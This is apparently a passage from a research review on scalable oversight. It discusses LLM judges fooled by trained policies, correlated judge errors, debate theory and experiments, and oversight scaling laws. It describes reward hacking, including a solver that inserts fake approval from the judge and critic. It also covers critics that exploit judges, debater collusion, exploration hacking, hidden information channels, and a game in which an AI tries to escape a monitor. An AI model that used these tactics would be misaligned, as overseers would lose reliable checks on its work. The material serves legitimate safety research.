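Zhou deliberately lowered the policy's accuracy on school mathematics to 20%, which is very low for this model, by switching off its reasoning mode and requiring it to return only a final answer and a trace of its working in a fixed format. This left plenty of errors for training to work on. When Zhou let the policy reason, accuracy was between 0.76 and 0.88, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy was only 0.086 to 0.125. The main result therefore describes a policy that is usually wrong. This may be normal on tasks at the edge of a system's ability, but the experiment created it artificially on an easy task.

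The gap has a simple formula. Let a be the policy's accuracy, f the judge's false-positive rate, and m its false-negative rate, the share of correct answers it rejects. The judge accepts a share 1 − m of the correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones, so its pass rate is a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f. Subtracting a gives

gap = (1 − a)f − am

This is the measure of fit to the verifier, written in terms of error rates. Before training, a was 0.209, f was 0.651 and m was about 0.036, so the gap was 0.515 − 0.008, or 0.507. After training, the gap averaged 0.735. More than two thirds of the final gap therefore existed before training, because the judge was lenient. The remaining 0.23 or so is the fit the policy learned.

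Since the pass rate f cannot exceed 1, the gap cannot exceed 1 − a for any judge. Experiments therefore cannot refute this bound, although Zhou presents it as one they could. It is still useful for identifying which policies could have a large gap. At 20% accuracy the gap can reach 0.8, and training brought it close to that. At 89% accuracy, on a test of common misconceptions, the gap could not have exceeded 0.11, and it was slightly negative.

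Training on the judge's verdicts caused the rise. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead and kept everything else the same, the gap hardly changed and accuracy rose by about 0.03. With Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge, however, the pass rate rose by 0.16 to 0.21 in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two.

### Why three judges were hardly better than one

If the policy had learned only its own quirks as a judge, other judges should have caught the errors. Zhou had four models that played no part in the training judge the answers. A judge's discrimination is the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, so a judge that cannot tell them apart scores zero.

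| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training | Discrimination before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own judge | 65.1% | 90.6% | 0.313 | 0.059 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 0.360 | 0.102 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 0.377 | 0.165 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 0.270 | 0.082 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 0.207 | 0.051 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all accepting | 43.8% | 55.2% | 0.311 | 0.086 |

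The errors carried over to every judge, most strongly to the larger Qwen models. Llama's false-positive rate rose by only about 9 percentage points, but it also rejected more correct answers, so it was nearly as bad at distinguishing them from wrong ones. A judge more than three times the policy's size still accepted over three quarters of the wrong answers.

The last row tests whether the three families' errors are independent. If they were, the share of wrong answers that all three accept would be the product of the separate rates, 0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918, or about 47%. The observed share was 55%, or 581 answers instead of roughly 497. Llama alone accepted 57%, so the other two judges caught only about 17 more errors out of more than a thousand. These figures come from the seed with the mildest result, and the average over all three seeds was 65%.

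For the untrained policy, the product of the three rates is about 24%, but all three judges accepted the same 44%. The overlap was therefore further above what independence would predict before training than after it.

Zhou explains both results by proposing that all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose half of a policy's wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Each judge accepts 50% overall, so independence predicts that all three accept 12.5%, but they actually accept 36.5%, nearly all of them plausible. Now suppose training makes every wrong answer plausible. Each judge accepts 90%, and all three accept 73%, as independence predicts. The correlation has vanished because no implausible errors are left, yet the panel unanimously accepts wrong answers twice as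 often. A low correlation between judges on a trained policy's answers is therefore poor evidence that one judge will catch the errors another misses.

Requiring two votes out of three has the same weakness, as does any other rule under which an extra acceptance never hurts an answer, because an answer that looks plausible enough to every judge will pass. Zhou also tried rewarding the policy only when all three judges accepted its answer. Accuracy did not change, but the share of wrong answers that fooled all three judges rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a fourth judge, which was not used in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

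### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge to solve the problem itself, and to reject the answer if unsure, left its false-positive rate at 0.719. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, which it could see throughout, and counted an acceptance only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 0.012, or about one wrong answer accepted in a sample of 128 questions.

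This is because a judge that reaches its answer independently can accept a wrong one only by making the same mistake, so its false-positive rate cannot exceed its error rate. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of these problems as a judge, which puts the limit at 0.07. The observed rate was lower because two wrong answers rarely coincide. The rate of 0.719 under the first instruction is about ten times the limit, so the policy's answer must have been influencing the judge's. Hiding the policy's answer worked equally well on the full test set, where the judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones.

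When Zhou used these blind solutions as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. The remedy stopped the policy from learning to fool the judge, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics stayed roughly flat.

The remedy was tested under unusually favorable conditions, because the judge was much stronger than the policy. The same model solved 93% of the problems as judge and about 20% as policy, because only the policy had to answer without reasoning. In scalable oversight, the policy is usually the stronger of the two. In the repeat with Gemma, the ordinary judge was also limited to 256 tokens (word fragments), while the blind solver could write 2,048, so some of the improvement there may come from the higher limit.

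Zhou tested a stronger and a weaker judge on 120 programming problems. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each problem, the judge picked one it accepted, and Zhou ran hidden tests on that program. No training took place, but letting the judge choose among 16 programs also favours errors that it overlooks. Having the 8-billion-parameter judge answer each problem first cut the gap between the judge's pass rate and the test results from 0.378 to 0.227. With the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, which got most of the problems wrong, the gap grew from 0.588 to 0.637.

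This limits the method's use in recursive reward modelling. The agent at each level is meant to attempt tasks that its helpers could not do, so a helper's own answer to the whole task would often be wrong. Answering first could still work for the separate checks that a person gives a helper, provided the helper is able to do them and their answers can be compared. This includes calculations but not judgments of a novel's quality, and Zhou leaves such open-ended work to future research.

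### Estimating whether a whole chain succeeds

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify oversight across an entire sequence of levels. They treat each level as a game between an overseer and a stronger system that tries to get past it. If the overseer wins, the stronger system counts as trusted and becomes the overseer at the next level. If the overseer loses at any level, the whole chain fails.

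The model uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. An overseer with rating G beats an opponent with rating H with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance of winning, and a 400-point lead gives the higher-rated side about 91%. In each game, every language model gets one rating as overseer and another as opponent. Engels and colleagues relate both ratings to general ability, measured by the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between models' answers. They assume that skill at a game stays flat until a model is able enough to play at all, then rises linearly with ability, and levels off once more ability no longer helps.

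The chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the probabilities of success at each level. Adding levels narrows the ability gap at each one, which improves the odds there, but it also adds chances to fail. Suppose overseers have a 400-point advantage over opponents of equal general ability, both sides gain one game point per general point, and the final system is 800 general points above the first overseer. The chain then succeeds 9% of the time with one level, 25% with two and 33% with four, and adding more than four lowers the chance of success. Without the 400-point advantage, a single level is best, and it succeeds only about 1% of the time.

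The researchers had 14 language models play four games. In Debate, the overseer is the judge. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy through discussion. In Backdoor Code, the opponent hides a harmful function in a program and the overseer must notice it. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates the outcome. With a gap of 400 points in general ability and the best number of levels, the estimated chances that oversight would succeed were 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames.

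Debate's figure is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. It is more useful to know that judges in Debate improved with general ability while debaters hardly did. In Backdoor Code, the opponents gained more from ability than the overseers did, because more capable models produced more backdoors that worked, though these were no harder to spot.

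All four estimates extrapolate beyond the data. The models' general ratings spanned fewer than 300 points, so a 400-point gap is larger than any Engels and colleagues observed, and they tested only single levels, never a chain. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the levels succeed or fail independently. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real levels may depend on each other, which could make errors compound or shrink.

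The games also tested models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, as they stood between February and April 2025. The researchers gave the opponents written instructions to deceive and did not train any model against another. In Zhou's experiment, two rounds of training raised the judge's false-positive rate from 65% to 91% while the policy got no better at mathematics. Ratings of general ability would not have predicted this change.

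## Debate in theory: hidden flaws and equilibria that training may miss

In debate, a model wins by exposing its opponent's mistakes, whereas the helpers in a recursive scheme gain nothing by exposing each other's. Irving and colleagues proved that, for idealised players, this makes honesty the winning strategy. The proof assumes a lot about the debaters, the judge and the training. Each assumption can fail, and each failure leads to a different kind of dependence between the system and its verifier.

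### Why honesty should win

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose a debater claims that there are 78,499 primes up to a million. The true number is 78,498, but the judge has no time to count them. The debater must also state how many primes lie in each half of the range. The two figures have to add up to 78,499, so at least one is wrong, and the opponent says which. The debater then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 splits, the dispute is over a single number, the judge checks whether it is prime, and the debater loses. A debater who starts with the right count can give correct figures at every split and will not lose.

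In a debate of two statements, the first debater wins if they can make a statement x that the judge H accepts whatever reply y the opponent gives. For a question q, this condition is written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1. Each further pair of statements adds another "there exists" (∃) and another "for all" (∀). If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, a judge who could alone solve only problems in P (those solvable in polynomial time) can settle any problem in PSPACE (those solvable with a polynomial amount of memory). Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) showed in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the judge need inspect only about log n bits of such a debate, where n is the size of the problem.

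These results describe debaters who play perfectly. If the opponent can expose every lie, lying loses, so both debaters should tell the truth at equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Irving and colleagues tested this on a small scale with two agents that revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier. With six pixels visible, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Unlike debaters who use language and can make false statements, these agents could not reveal a false pixel.

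Even a perfect equilibrium determines only the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that a debater often has several truthful ways to win and can choose among them for some other purpose. In the paper's model, a debater reports a series of probabilities and shifts each one by too little to affect the outcome. The information these shifts carry about an unrelated matter can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

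### What the argument takes for granted

The opponent in the prime-counting debate had to know the right count for every part of the range. The PSPACE theorem assumes debaters have unlimited computing power, so they would always know this. Real debaters have limited computing power, and if one is much stronger than the other, it may be able to tell lies the weaker one cannot refute. Irving and colleagues suggested using the same model on both sides, which equalises their strength but makes them more likely to miss the same flaw. If a comparable opponent would have caught the flaw, the policy's success is co-adaptation. If no opponent of similar strength could have found it, the judge and opponent together form a verifier with a blind spot, and the policy can fit that verifier like any other.

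The judge must also settle the last step correctly. Errors there can lead to ordinary fit to the verifier, because a debater can steer the dispute towards points that the judge gets wrong. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on a system trained by debate. They expect the judge's random errors to average out over training, and worry only about systematic ones, such as favouring claims that appeal to human biases.

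*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to worry about random errors too. In its model, the debaters have to learn from the verdicts how the judge decides. For some families of judges, k wrong verdicts cause wrong answers in proportion to k × d, where d is the number of mistakes the best debaters would make with a flawless judge. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the true answer after each attempt, k wrong labels cause only about k mistakes, plus smaller terms. If d is 10 and the judge errs in 1% of debates, something like 10% of the answers could be wrong. These are worst cases with judges constructed for the purpose, so they don't show how a human judge's lapses would affect training.

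Collusion between the debaters would defeat the scheme, but the game is zero-sum, so neither gains reward by helping the other. Irving and colleagues warned that a well-meant change could create an incentive to collude. If both debaters earned a reward for appearing honest, for example, they could agree on lies that fit together. A debater that hacked the software running the debate could also let both sides win every time. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) lists collusion against humans as a clear failure mode of debate.

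A zero-sum reward does not protect against collusion if the debaters have goals other than the reward. If two copies of a model share the goal of getting a certain answer accepted, which copy wins may be irrelevant to that goal. Buhl and colleagues extend the concern to a model trained to imitate the human judge, which might misrepresent human judgement to favour the system it is judging. Collusion between debaters is an extreme form of co-adaptation, which an outside opponent could expose. These concerns rest on reasoning about incentives, and no observed case supports them.

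Finally, training has to reach the equilibrium and stay there. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and forget how to refute lies because they no longer meet any, so when one starts lying again, it wins for a while. Honesty in this cycle relies on opposition, since it lasts only while the opponent can refute lies. Adding opponents from earlier stages of training sometimes prevents the cycle.

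Training can also stop at a local equilibrium, where neither debater gains from a small change in strategy even though a very different strategy would do better. Buhl and colleagues are most concerned about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain winning arguments so that training cannot reinforce them. They know of no robust way to rule this out. They also don't count on the system staying honest once debate ends, so they plan to keep debating its answers, and retraining it on the results, for as long as it is in use. This is a sensible precaution, but it still relies on an opponent to keep the system honest.

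### Flaws that neither debater can find

The best-developed objection to debate is that the opponent may be unable to find the flaw in a false argument. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) had people debate physics problems in front of judges who reasoned well but knew little physics. Dishonest debaters used several tricks, such as making an ambiguous statement and later choosing whichever meaning suited them, and the researchers changed the rules to stop these tricks. They found no rule that stopped what they called the obfuscated argument, in which a debater splits a false claim into many subclaims and both sides know that one is false but not which one.

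A construction from formal logic shows how easy it can be to hide a flaw. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Because F is false, the second assertion is false if A is true, and otherwise the first is false. An opponent who cannot work out whether A is true has to guess which assertion is false. The debater can split each assertion again in a similar way, using a new statement each time. After seven rounds there are 128 subclaims, exactly one of them false, and an opponent choosing at random finds it less than 1% of the time.

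The human debaters used a similar strategy in ordinary language. They looked for a subclaim that would probably be true if their answer was right and had about an even chance of being true if their answer was wrong. They made sure it sounded like something an honest debater would say, then argued that it supported their answer. After repeating this enough times, they were either defending something true or had a stock of false premises to build on.

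A judge can't safely distrust every long argument whose opponent claims it contains a mistake they can't find, because a dishonest opponent can make the same claim about a correct argument. Almost every step of a flawed argument can be right, so a few checks won't distinguish it from a correct one. When the researchers wrote out honest physics arguments, they found that the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single step, which they thought was probably unreasonable. They concluded that we can trust an argument only if random checks would reveal its flaws, either because it is short or because it would take many flaws to make its conclusion wrong.

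Barnes and Christiano could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying. But when a reader asked in the post's comments whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically. The debaters were also people, and a model trained to win might be better or worse at constructing such arguments.

One remedy is to make the debaters write out the complete argument in a form a person could check. The original theory needed an honest debater able to simulate an exponentially long computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents protocols that require the complete written argument but need only a polynomial number of steps from the honest debater. For a large piece of software, that argument would mean documentation explaining how and why every part works,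 so debate would save much less labour than intended.

### Prover-estimator debate, move by move

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes a different remedy. The opponent becomes an "estimator" that states how likely each subclaim is to be true, instead of having to find the flaw, and the prover chooses which subclaim to pursue. Let d be the number of times the prover will split a claim, and let r be a fixed number between 0 and 1. The debate runs as follows.

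1. The prover answers the question with yes or no. The estimator states the probability that the right answer is yes. A trusted random draw produces "yes" with that probability, and the prover earns r^(d+1) if the draw matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability p for the current claim is too low (s = 1), about right (s = 0) or too high (s = −1). It then splits the claim into subclaims, whose truth or falsity determines whether the claim holds.
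3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw picks one combination according to those probabilities. Let m be 1 if this combination makes the claim true and 0 if it makes it false. The prover earns r^k · s · (m − p), where k is the number of splits left, including this one.
5. The prover chooses one subclaim to pursue. This becomes the current claim, with the probability the estimator has just given it, and steps 2 to 5 repeat until no splits are left.
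6. The prover says once more whether p is too low or too high, and a human judgement h settles the last claim (1 for true, 0 for false). The prover earns s · (h − p).

The estimator's reward is always the negative of the prover's. The reward in step 4 depends on whether the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims agree with its earlier estimate for the claim, and the prover gains only if it correctly predicts the direction of a discrepancy. The weights grow as the debate proceeds. With two splits and r = 1/4, they are 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1, so the human judgement, which comes last, counts most.

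Suppose the prover defends a false claim by splitting it once into 100 subclaims that would all have to be true. The estimator can determine that exactly one is false, but not which one. It gives the claim itself a probability of 0, so the prover earns nothing in step 1. It then gives a probability of 1/100 to each of the 100 combinations in which one subclaim is false and the rest are true. Each subclaim is therefore 99% likely to be true, but the claim is false in all 100 combinations. This agrees with the 0, so the prover also earns nothing in step 4. The estimator needs joint probabilities for this, because 100 independent subclaims at 0.99 would all be true about 37% of the time, and the prover could have earned a reward from the contradiction.

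The prover must now choose a subclaim, and it can't tell which is false either. If it says that 0.99 is too low, it gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, for an average of zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero, so the prover gains nothing on average from the obfuscated argument. Under the older rules, the opponent had to pick one subclaim to attack, so the prover would have won 99 times in 100.

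A prover that did know where the flaw was could choose that subclaim, say "too high" and earn 0.99. The theorem deals with this by assuming an estimator that can consult the prover's strategy and has somewhat more computing power. The guarantee does not cover a prover with knowledge its estimator cannot access.

The figure of 100 is also only illustrative. The bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in a round. With 100 subclaims in one round, this factor is about 10^90. Using two rounds of ten subclaims reduces it to about a billion, and using seven rounds of two reduces it to 64. However, each extra round makes the first payment smaller.

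### Why the argument has to be stable

The estimator could also use those probabilities to cast doubt on a true claim. Suppose all 100 subclaims are true. An honest estimator gives the claim and every subclaim probability 1, so the prover gains r² in the opening draw and nothing after it. A dishonest estimator pretends that some unknown subclaim is false, giving the claim probability 0 and each subclaim 0.99 as before. The prover no longer gains r², cannot show any inconsistency, and gains only 0.01 when the human confirms whichever subclaim it picks. If r is 1/4, the estimator loses 0.0625 by being honest and only 0.01 by lying, so it has an incentive to lie.

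The stability condition limits this. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probability of each subclaim change the outcome for the whole claim with probability at most ρ · ε. In the example, errors of 0.01 are enough to overturn the claim with certainty, so ρ has to be at least 100. The protocol sets r to 1/ρ. With r at 1/100, the estimator loses 0.0001 by being honest and still loses 0.01 by lying, so it no longer benefits from the lie. But a correct prover now receives very little reward, and the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows in proportion to ρ^d.

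Arguments that rest on many pieces of evidence do better. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most do. Overturning the claim requires discrediting a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. Picking that quarter at random gives each favourable study an error probability of 1/4 and overturns the claim with certainty, so ρ is 4.

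*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* separates two guarantees. An honest prover with a stable argument, who can answer every subclaim, earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any estimator. And for any prover, there is an estimator that holds its average earnings to about that amount times the share of questions the prover answers correctly. Only the first guarantee needs stability, because an estimator can express justified doubt about a bad argument whether or not the argument is stable. When a true claim has only unstable arguments, the protocol turns it down. That makes the protocol less useful, but it doesn't reward a false answer. (An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that left an error in the main theorem, which three later co-authors found and fixed.)

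*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) summarizes the work for a general audience. In a comment on it, Barnes praised the formal result but did not think it should change many minds about obfuscated arguments. Barnes argued that the original problem was to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and that anyone can be safe by rejecting both. This objection is strongest for mathematics and software, where a single bad step can ruin everything. The protocol's designers accept part of it. They suggest leaving mathematical subclaims to machine-checked proofs and using the estimator for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

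### A trial with small models

The proof that a good estimator exists constructs one by gradient descent, but every step uses the true answers, so developers could not train an estimator this way on the questions that matter. For real training, the designers recommend updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover, so that the prover always faces an estimator close to the best reply.

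Guan and Hou (2026) followed that advice in *When Debate Fails*. Both players started as the language model Llama 3.2 1B and debated multiple-choice questions about long passages from the QuALITY reading test. Two stronger models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human and ruled on the final subclaims by majority vote. The run lasted up to 100 iterations, with three debates per question. Guan and Hou trained the estimator at every iteration to minimise the squared difference between its probabilities and the rulings. They trained the prover at every fifth iteration, using group relative policy optimisation with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The prover's reward favoured exposing the estimator's errors and reaching correct final answers.

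Neither player improved much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and its squared error fluctuated between iterations. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its distance from the starting model hardly changed. Results were similar for models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, with prover rewards near zero. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator answered close to 0.5 every time, even though its input included the passage.

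Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn. They also report in their abstract that the agents converged on degenerate strategies that exploit the estimator's weaknesses or convey no information. Their results contain plenty of uninformative play but no demonstrated exploit, and the prover barely changed from its starting point, so it did not converge on a strategy. If the incentives were misdirecting training, we would expect reward hacking instead.

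The rival explanation is that these players never met the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires a prover that can answer its own subclaims, an estimator that replies almost as well as possible, stable arguments and a reliable final judge. Guan and Hou report incoherent subclaims, an estimator that did not become calibrated, and noisy rewards only weakly related to correctness. The prover also received at most 20 updates in the main run. The results with larger models are some evidence that size isn't the whole explanation, but 8 billion parameters is still small, and that run took four days for 120 iterations. Kenton and colleagues' larger models did learn from training with a critic.

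The rival explanation fits this evidence better, and the paper lists much of it among its own limitations. The debates were too shallow for the arguments that worry Barnes and Christiano, and none of the tests planted a hidden flaw, so the experiment provides little evidence about obfuscation either way. Guan and Hou propose a more informative sequence, which first trains the estimator on subclaims whose truth is certain, continues until its probabilities are accurate, and only then trains a prover against it. If the prover still learned to benefit from false answers, the case for a structural mismatch would be much stronger.

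### Winning every round with the wrong answer

Theory offers cleaner evidence that good incentives at equilibrium do not guarantee learning. Lechner and colleagues construct a game that repeats the same yes-or-no question every round. A proposer gives an answer and one of two arguments, one decisive and one weak. The judge returns the correct answer if the proposer uses the decisive argument, whatever the responder says, but repeats the responder's answer if the proposer uses the weak one. Neither debater knows which answer is correct or which argument is decisive, and they learn only from the verdicts.

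The proposer picks an answer and an argument at random and keeps them until it loses. Suppose the responder always agrees with it. One time in four, the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument, wins every round and never changes. At least a quarter of all answers are therefore wrong on average, however long the game continues. Over the whole game, the proposer loses at most 1.5 rounds on average. A responder that always disagreed would lead it to the correct answer after an average of 1.5 losses.

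Even agreeing with the proposer is optimal for the responder by one common standard, which judges a strategy by its worst-case losses. In the worst case, the proposer has the correct answer and the decisive argument, so the responder loses every round whatever it does, and all its strategies do equally badly. Lechner and colleagues therefore judge the responder by its regret, meaning the losses it could have avoided. They prove that the number of wrong answers never exceeds the two debaters' combined regret. However, a developer cannot measure this regret directly, because that requires knowing when the proposer was right.

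Reinforcement learning would probably escape this equilibrium. It rewards the responder for beating the opponent it faces, so a responder that occasionally disagreed would sometimes win and learn to disagree more. The danger is greater if the responder never tries disagreeing, as with collusion or exploration hacking. The proposer would then win almost every debate in the training record, and only a different responder would reveal that its answers are wrong.

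In another constructed game, debaters that do minimise their worst-case regret can still be wrong in half the rounds, while two cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues therefore suggest that developers explore training with cooperating models. But the proof assumes that the cooperating debaters both aim to make as few mistakes as possible, and a developer cannot assume this of an untrusted policy. Rewarding two such policies jointly would bring back the incentive to collude that the zero-sum game removes.

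## Debate in training: what an opponent changes

Until 2026, few researchers had trained language models to debate, so nobody knew how far training would run into the problems that debate theory predicts. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was an early attempt. Its debaters learned by self-play on multiple-choice questions about long passages, and each had an even chance of being assigned a wrong answer. A judge was right 4 percentage points more often with the fully trained debaters than with an earlier version of them. Training a lone consultant, which argues for one answer unopposed, brought no such gain. But two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments helped the judge nearly as much as a debate did, so either the debaters weren't really refuting each other or the judge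 wasn't using the refutations.

Those debaters did not choose their answers, so the experiment could not show whether debate training improves a model's answers. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with the frozen, weaker judge described earlier.

### One model in two roles

A single policy model plays both solver and critic. As solver, it receives a competition-style mathematics problem, reasons in private, and writes a solution that ends in a final answer. As critic, it sees the problem and the written solution, reasons in private again, and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The judge then decides whether the solver's final answer is correct.

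The judge gives eight separate verdicts on each debate. The solver's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's is 1 minus that share. If six of the eight favour the solver, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. A critic that exceeds its word limit loses reward in proportion to the excess.

Training in either role updates the same parameters. For each problem, the training program picks one role at random, samples several responses in that role, and keeps any earlier turn fixed. About half of each batch therefore trains the solver. The researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep the two-player game stable, and debate took longer to reach its best accuracy than training on the judge alone. They compared debate with judge-only training and with training on the reference answers, which gives a rough ceiling. All the results below come from problems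 the model did not train on.

To measure the judge, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient. Let TP be the number of correct answers the judge accepts, FN the correct answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts, and TN the wrong answers it rejects. Then

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts carry no information about correctness, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that accepts 63 of the correct ones and 9 of the wrong ones has an MCC of about 0.61. If the solver becomes more persuasive but no more accurate, the same judge might accept 68 of the correct ones and 24 of the wrong ones. The solver's acceptance rate would then rise from 72% to 92%, while the judge's MCC would fall to about 0.29.

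Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in this coefficient during training. The coefficient also shifts a little when the solver's accuracy changes, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. In the example, a rise in accuracy from 70% to 75% would lower it by only about 0.01, so this effect matters little over the range of accuracies in this experiment.

### A small gain in accuracy that lasted

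In the judge-only runs, the coefficient declined steadily, and reward kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall. With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

The peaks themselves were close together: 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the reference answers. Debate therefore recovered this fraction of the gap between the judge and the ground truth:

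(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

That 45% is less precise than it looks because the ceiling comes from a single training run, while the first two peaks pool three and four runs respectively. A ceiling one point higher would make the fraction 37%, and one point lower would make it 57%. The researchers also estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

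The more useful result is that accuracy with debate held up as training continued. Without reference answers, a developer would probably train past the peak without noticing, which does far less harm with debate than with the judge alone.

Without an opponent, the solver learned a fairly crude strategy of inserting comments into its solutions that impersonated the judge or the critic. About 90% of solutions contained these comments when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 over the same training.

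One published example is a problem about a secretary who always types the top letter on a pile. The boss delivers nine letters in order during the day, and by lunchtime the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The solver assumed that letter 9 always comes first in the afternoon, so that the order depends only on which of letters 1 to 7 remain, and answered 2⁷ = 128. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon, so the correct count is 704. The solution included invented approval from both the critic and the judge, and the real judge accepted it.

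These exploits spread easily from one problem to another. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the data, hacking began sooner. When they based the reward on reference answers, it was much higher on the training problems than on new ones, and this gap was far larger with the smaller dataset. The gap was much smaller when the reward came from the judge. They suggest this is because a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every problem, while mathematical skill is more specific to each. If so, a model could learn to hack from even a few problems where hacking raises its reward, and this habit could affect its answers to the rest.

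Late in debate training, the solver no longer showed the same hacking behaviour, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The researchers don't know exactly why the critic has this effect. A real critique probably makes imaginary approval much less convincing, but that would explain only the crudest exploits.

The researchers also tested for the cycling that Irving and colleagues feared, in which honest debaters forget how to refute lies. They ran a cross-play test that matched solvers and critics from nearby stages of one run, up to 5% of training apart. Later solvers did better against a given critic until about 40% of the way through training, and later critics did better against a given solver until about 25%. After that, neither side improved consistently, and the researchers saw no clear cycling. This is reasonable evidence that the game had stabilized,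 but it is weak evidence about co-adaptation, because every opponent came from the same run and could share the same habits.

### The critic hacks the judge too

The critic earns reward whenever the judge rejects the solution, so it has as much incentive as the solver to exploit the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer. The judge favoured long arguments, so the critic soon won on almost every problem, and accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think this kind of hacking is probably the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

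The collapse makes sense because the reward hardly distinguishes right solutions from wrong ones when the critic wins nearly every debate. Both get almost no reward, and any small differences that remain may depend more on style than on correctness.

With the limit in place, the critic developed two main strategies. It pointed out steps that the solver had skipped or failed to justify, and it quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number could be complex. In one published debate, the solver claimed a minimum at a value the variables could not take. The critic pointed this out in under 100 words, and the judge ruled against the solution. In another, the critic accused a correct solution of contradicting itself, but the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection.

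The critic's instructions made no lasting difference. One version asked it to confirm correct solutions and raise only flaws that mattered, and another asked for the strongest evidence against the solution. Early in training the critic often conceded, but its reward of 1 − r overrode the request for honesty, and by the end it rarely conceded under either version.

In their public account, Kenton and colleagues accept a critic that lies. They keep only the solver's first answer when the system goes into use, so the critic matters only for its effect on that answer. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the client has done. They were still unhappy with the critiques, which often relied on bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge reject the solution.

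Accepting a dishonest critic is reasonable as long as right answers still earn more than wrong ones. That condition failed in the runs without a word limit. The limit has a drawback, though, since 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle mistake in a long argument. The researchers also chose their restrictions on a task where they could see accuracy collapse. Without reference answers, a developer could still notice that the critic was winning almost everything, but would find it harder to tell whether a smaller imbalance was harming the answers.

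In a concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss, accuracy rose during debate training even though the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticism. This kind of hacking can either leave the solver able to learn or prevent it from learning, depending on whether the judge still accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. If a harsh critic leads the judge to accept only 40% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, the judge is mistaken about most correct solutions, but they still receive four times as much reward on average as wrong ones, so training continues to favour them. If the critic pushes both acceptance rates down to 2%, the solver can no longer learn anything from the verdicts.

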